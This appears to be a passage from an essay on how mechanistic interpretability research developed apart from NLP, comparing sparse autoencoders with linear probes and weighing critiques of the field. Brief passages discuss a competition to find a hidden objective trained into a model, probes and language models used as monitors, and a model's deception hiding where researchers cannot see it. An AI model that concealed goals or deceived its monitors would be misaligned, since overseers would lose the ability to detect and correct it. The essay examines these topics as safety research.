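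Discovering unknown concepts matters for safety because nobody can train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of. Marks and colleagues ran a competition in which teams had to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and according to Nanda, teams with sparse autoencoders won. Marks later acknowledged that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also worked well. Kantamneni and colleagues describe this pattern, in which a promising result looks weaker beside a better baseline. But in one small example from their own study, a single sparse autoencoder feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on sentences that a grammar dataset had apparently mislabelled.

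The results on harmful requests may be the best evidence that neglecting older methods harmed safety research. NLP researchers had used linear probes since about 2016, and Nanda now considers them cheap enough to run on every conversation. He says using a second language model as a monitor might cost 100 times as much. If safety researchers had taken probes more seriously in 2023, companies might have had good monitors sooner.

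The researchers who invested in sparse autoencoders took more than a year to compare them carefully with probes, but isolation didn't necessarily cause the delay. They knew what probes were, and some had used them. They expected the newer tool to do better.

### What researchers gained by working apart

Saphra and Wiegreffe criticise the core community for repeating old methods and old arguments about correlation and causation. But they also call its approach "crucial and novel within computer vision" and give it similar credit for induction heads.

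A separate community could pursue questions that others had set aside. Circuits researchers kept studying what individual neurons and weights were doing, despite doubts in NLP about single neurons and the bad reputation of saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the community was also particularly interested in resolving polysemantic neurons, a problem NLP researchers had noticed too. Closer contact might have improved this work, or it might have discouraged some people from starting it.

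The new framing also attracted people. Nanda calls the field "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning clever people find the puzzle hard to resist. He also attributes its popularity to its tutorials and to how little computing power a beginner needs. But he thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other safety research. He does not think all of those people would have done other safety work instead, because some are much better suited to this field.

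Duplicated work can serve as a check on results. Suppose a study has a 20% chance of reporting an effect that isn't real. If two studies make their mistakes independently, the chance that both report it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If both use the same flawed baseline, that chance could be as high as 20%. Mu and Andreas reported polysemantic neurons in 2020, the same year as Olah's team, and agreement between two groups with different methods made the finding more credible. But a deliberate replication would provide the same check and would also tell readers that the two results are related, which they often have to find out for themselves when the duplication is accidental.

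### Is the whole approach mistaken?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more basic criticism in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that mechanistic interpretability would disappoint no matter how widely its researchers read. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can grasp takes up about a kilobyte, so a paragraph explaining the full model would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. An explanation that short would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

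Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla answered multiple-choice questions. The components they found explained the behaviour less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change behaviour.

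Some of these failures were other people's, since the list includes saliency maps, which the circuits researchers had rejected. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, a top-down approach, and Yonatan Belinkov complained that his paper on it ignored earlier research. The top-down approach was therefore no better protected against isolation.

The argument about length is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. An explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter, as it was for modular addition, and a monitor for harmful requests needs only one direction in activation space. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer. Wiblin raised a similar point with Nanda, that a model's deception could be in the 10% of the model that researchers don't understand.

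Nanda accepted much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's pessimism, though he was not replying to them. He no longer expects anyone to understand models completely, or to show with certainty that a model is not deceptive. He does not think any other method can provide that certainty either, so he would combine several imperfect ones. A method that catches deception only some of the time would still be valuable. The results on probes support him, but a probe can be useful without revealing any mechanism, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the bottom-up research that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise.

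### Estimating the lost progress

Anyone can compare two papers and their dates to show that work was duplicated. To show that safety suffered, they would also have to estimate whether researchers who knew the earlier work would have believed it, changed their plans, and then produced something that made a model safer. Each step is uncertain, and nobody can rerun the past few years to check. Barez and colleagues list opportunity costs among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, but those costs also depend on what researchers would have done otherwise, which cannot be observed.

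Factors other than isolation could also explain slow progress. Enthusiasm for a new method can explain the heavy investment in sparse autoencoders, especially after Anthropic's results in 2023. Weak incentives may matter too. Casper argued that interpretability lacked benchmarks that rewarded useful results, and a commenter who rejected the rest of his case agreed with him about incentives. Some of the problems are also hard. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training probes with labels will require accurate answers even for models with more knowledge than people have. The NLP literature had no solution to that problem, so interpretability researchers did not overlook one there.

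Useful results can also go unnoticed within a community. In the same discussion as Marks, a researcher recalled comparing simple methods during the MATS training programme in 2023, when others there were starting work on sparse autoencoders. Linear probes classified very well but mostly relied on spurious patterns. An even simpler method, subtracting one class's average activation from the other's, worked well for both classification and steering. The results appeared only as one figure in the representation engineering paper, and the researcher thought in hindsight that they had deserved more attention.
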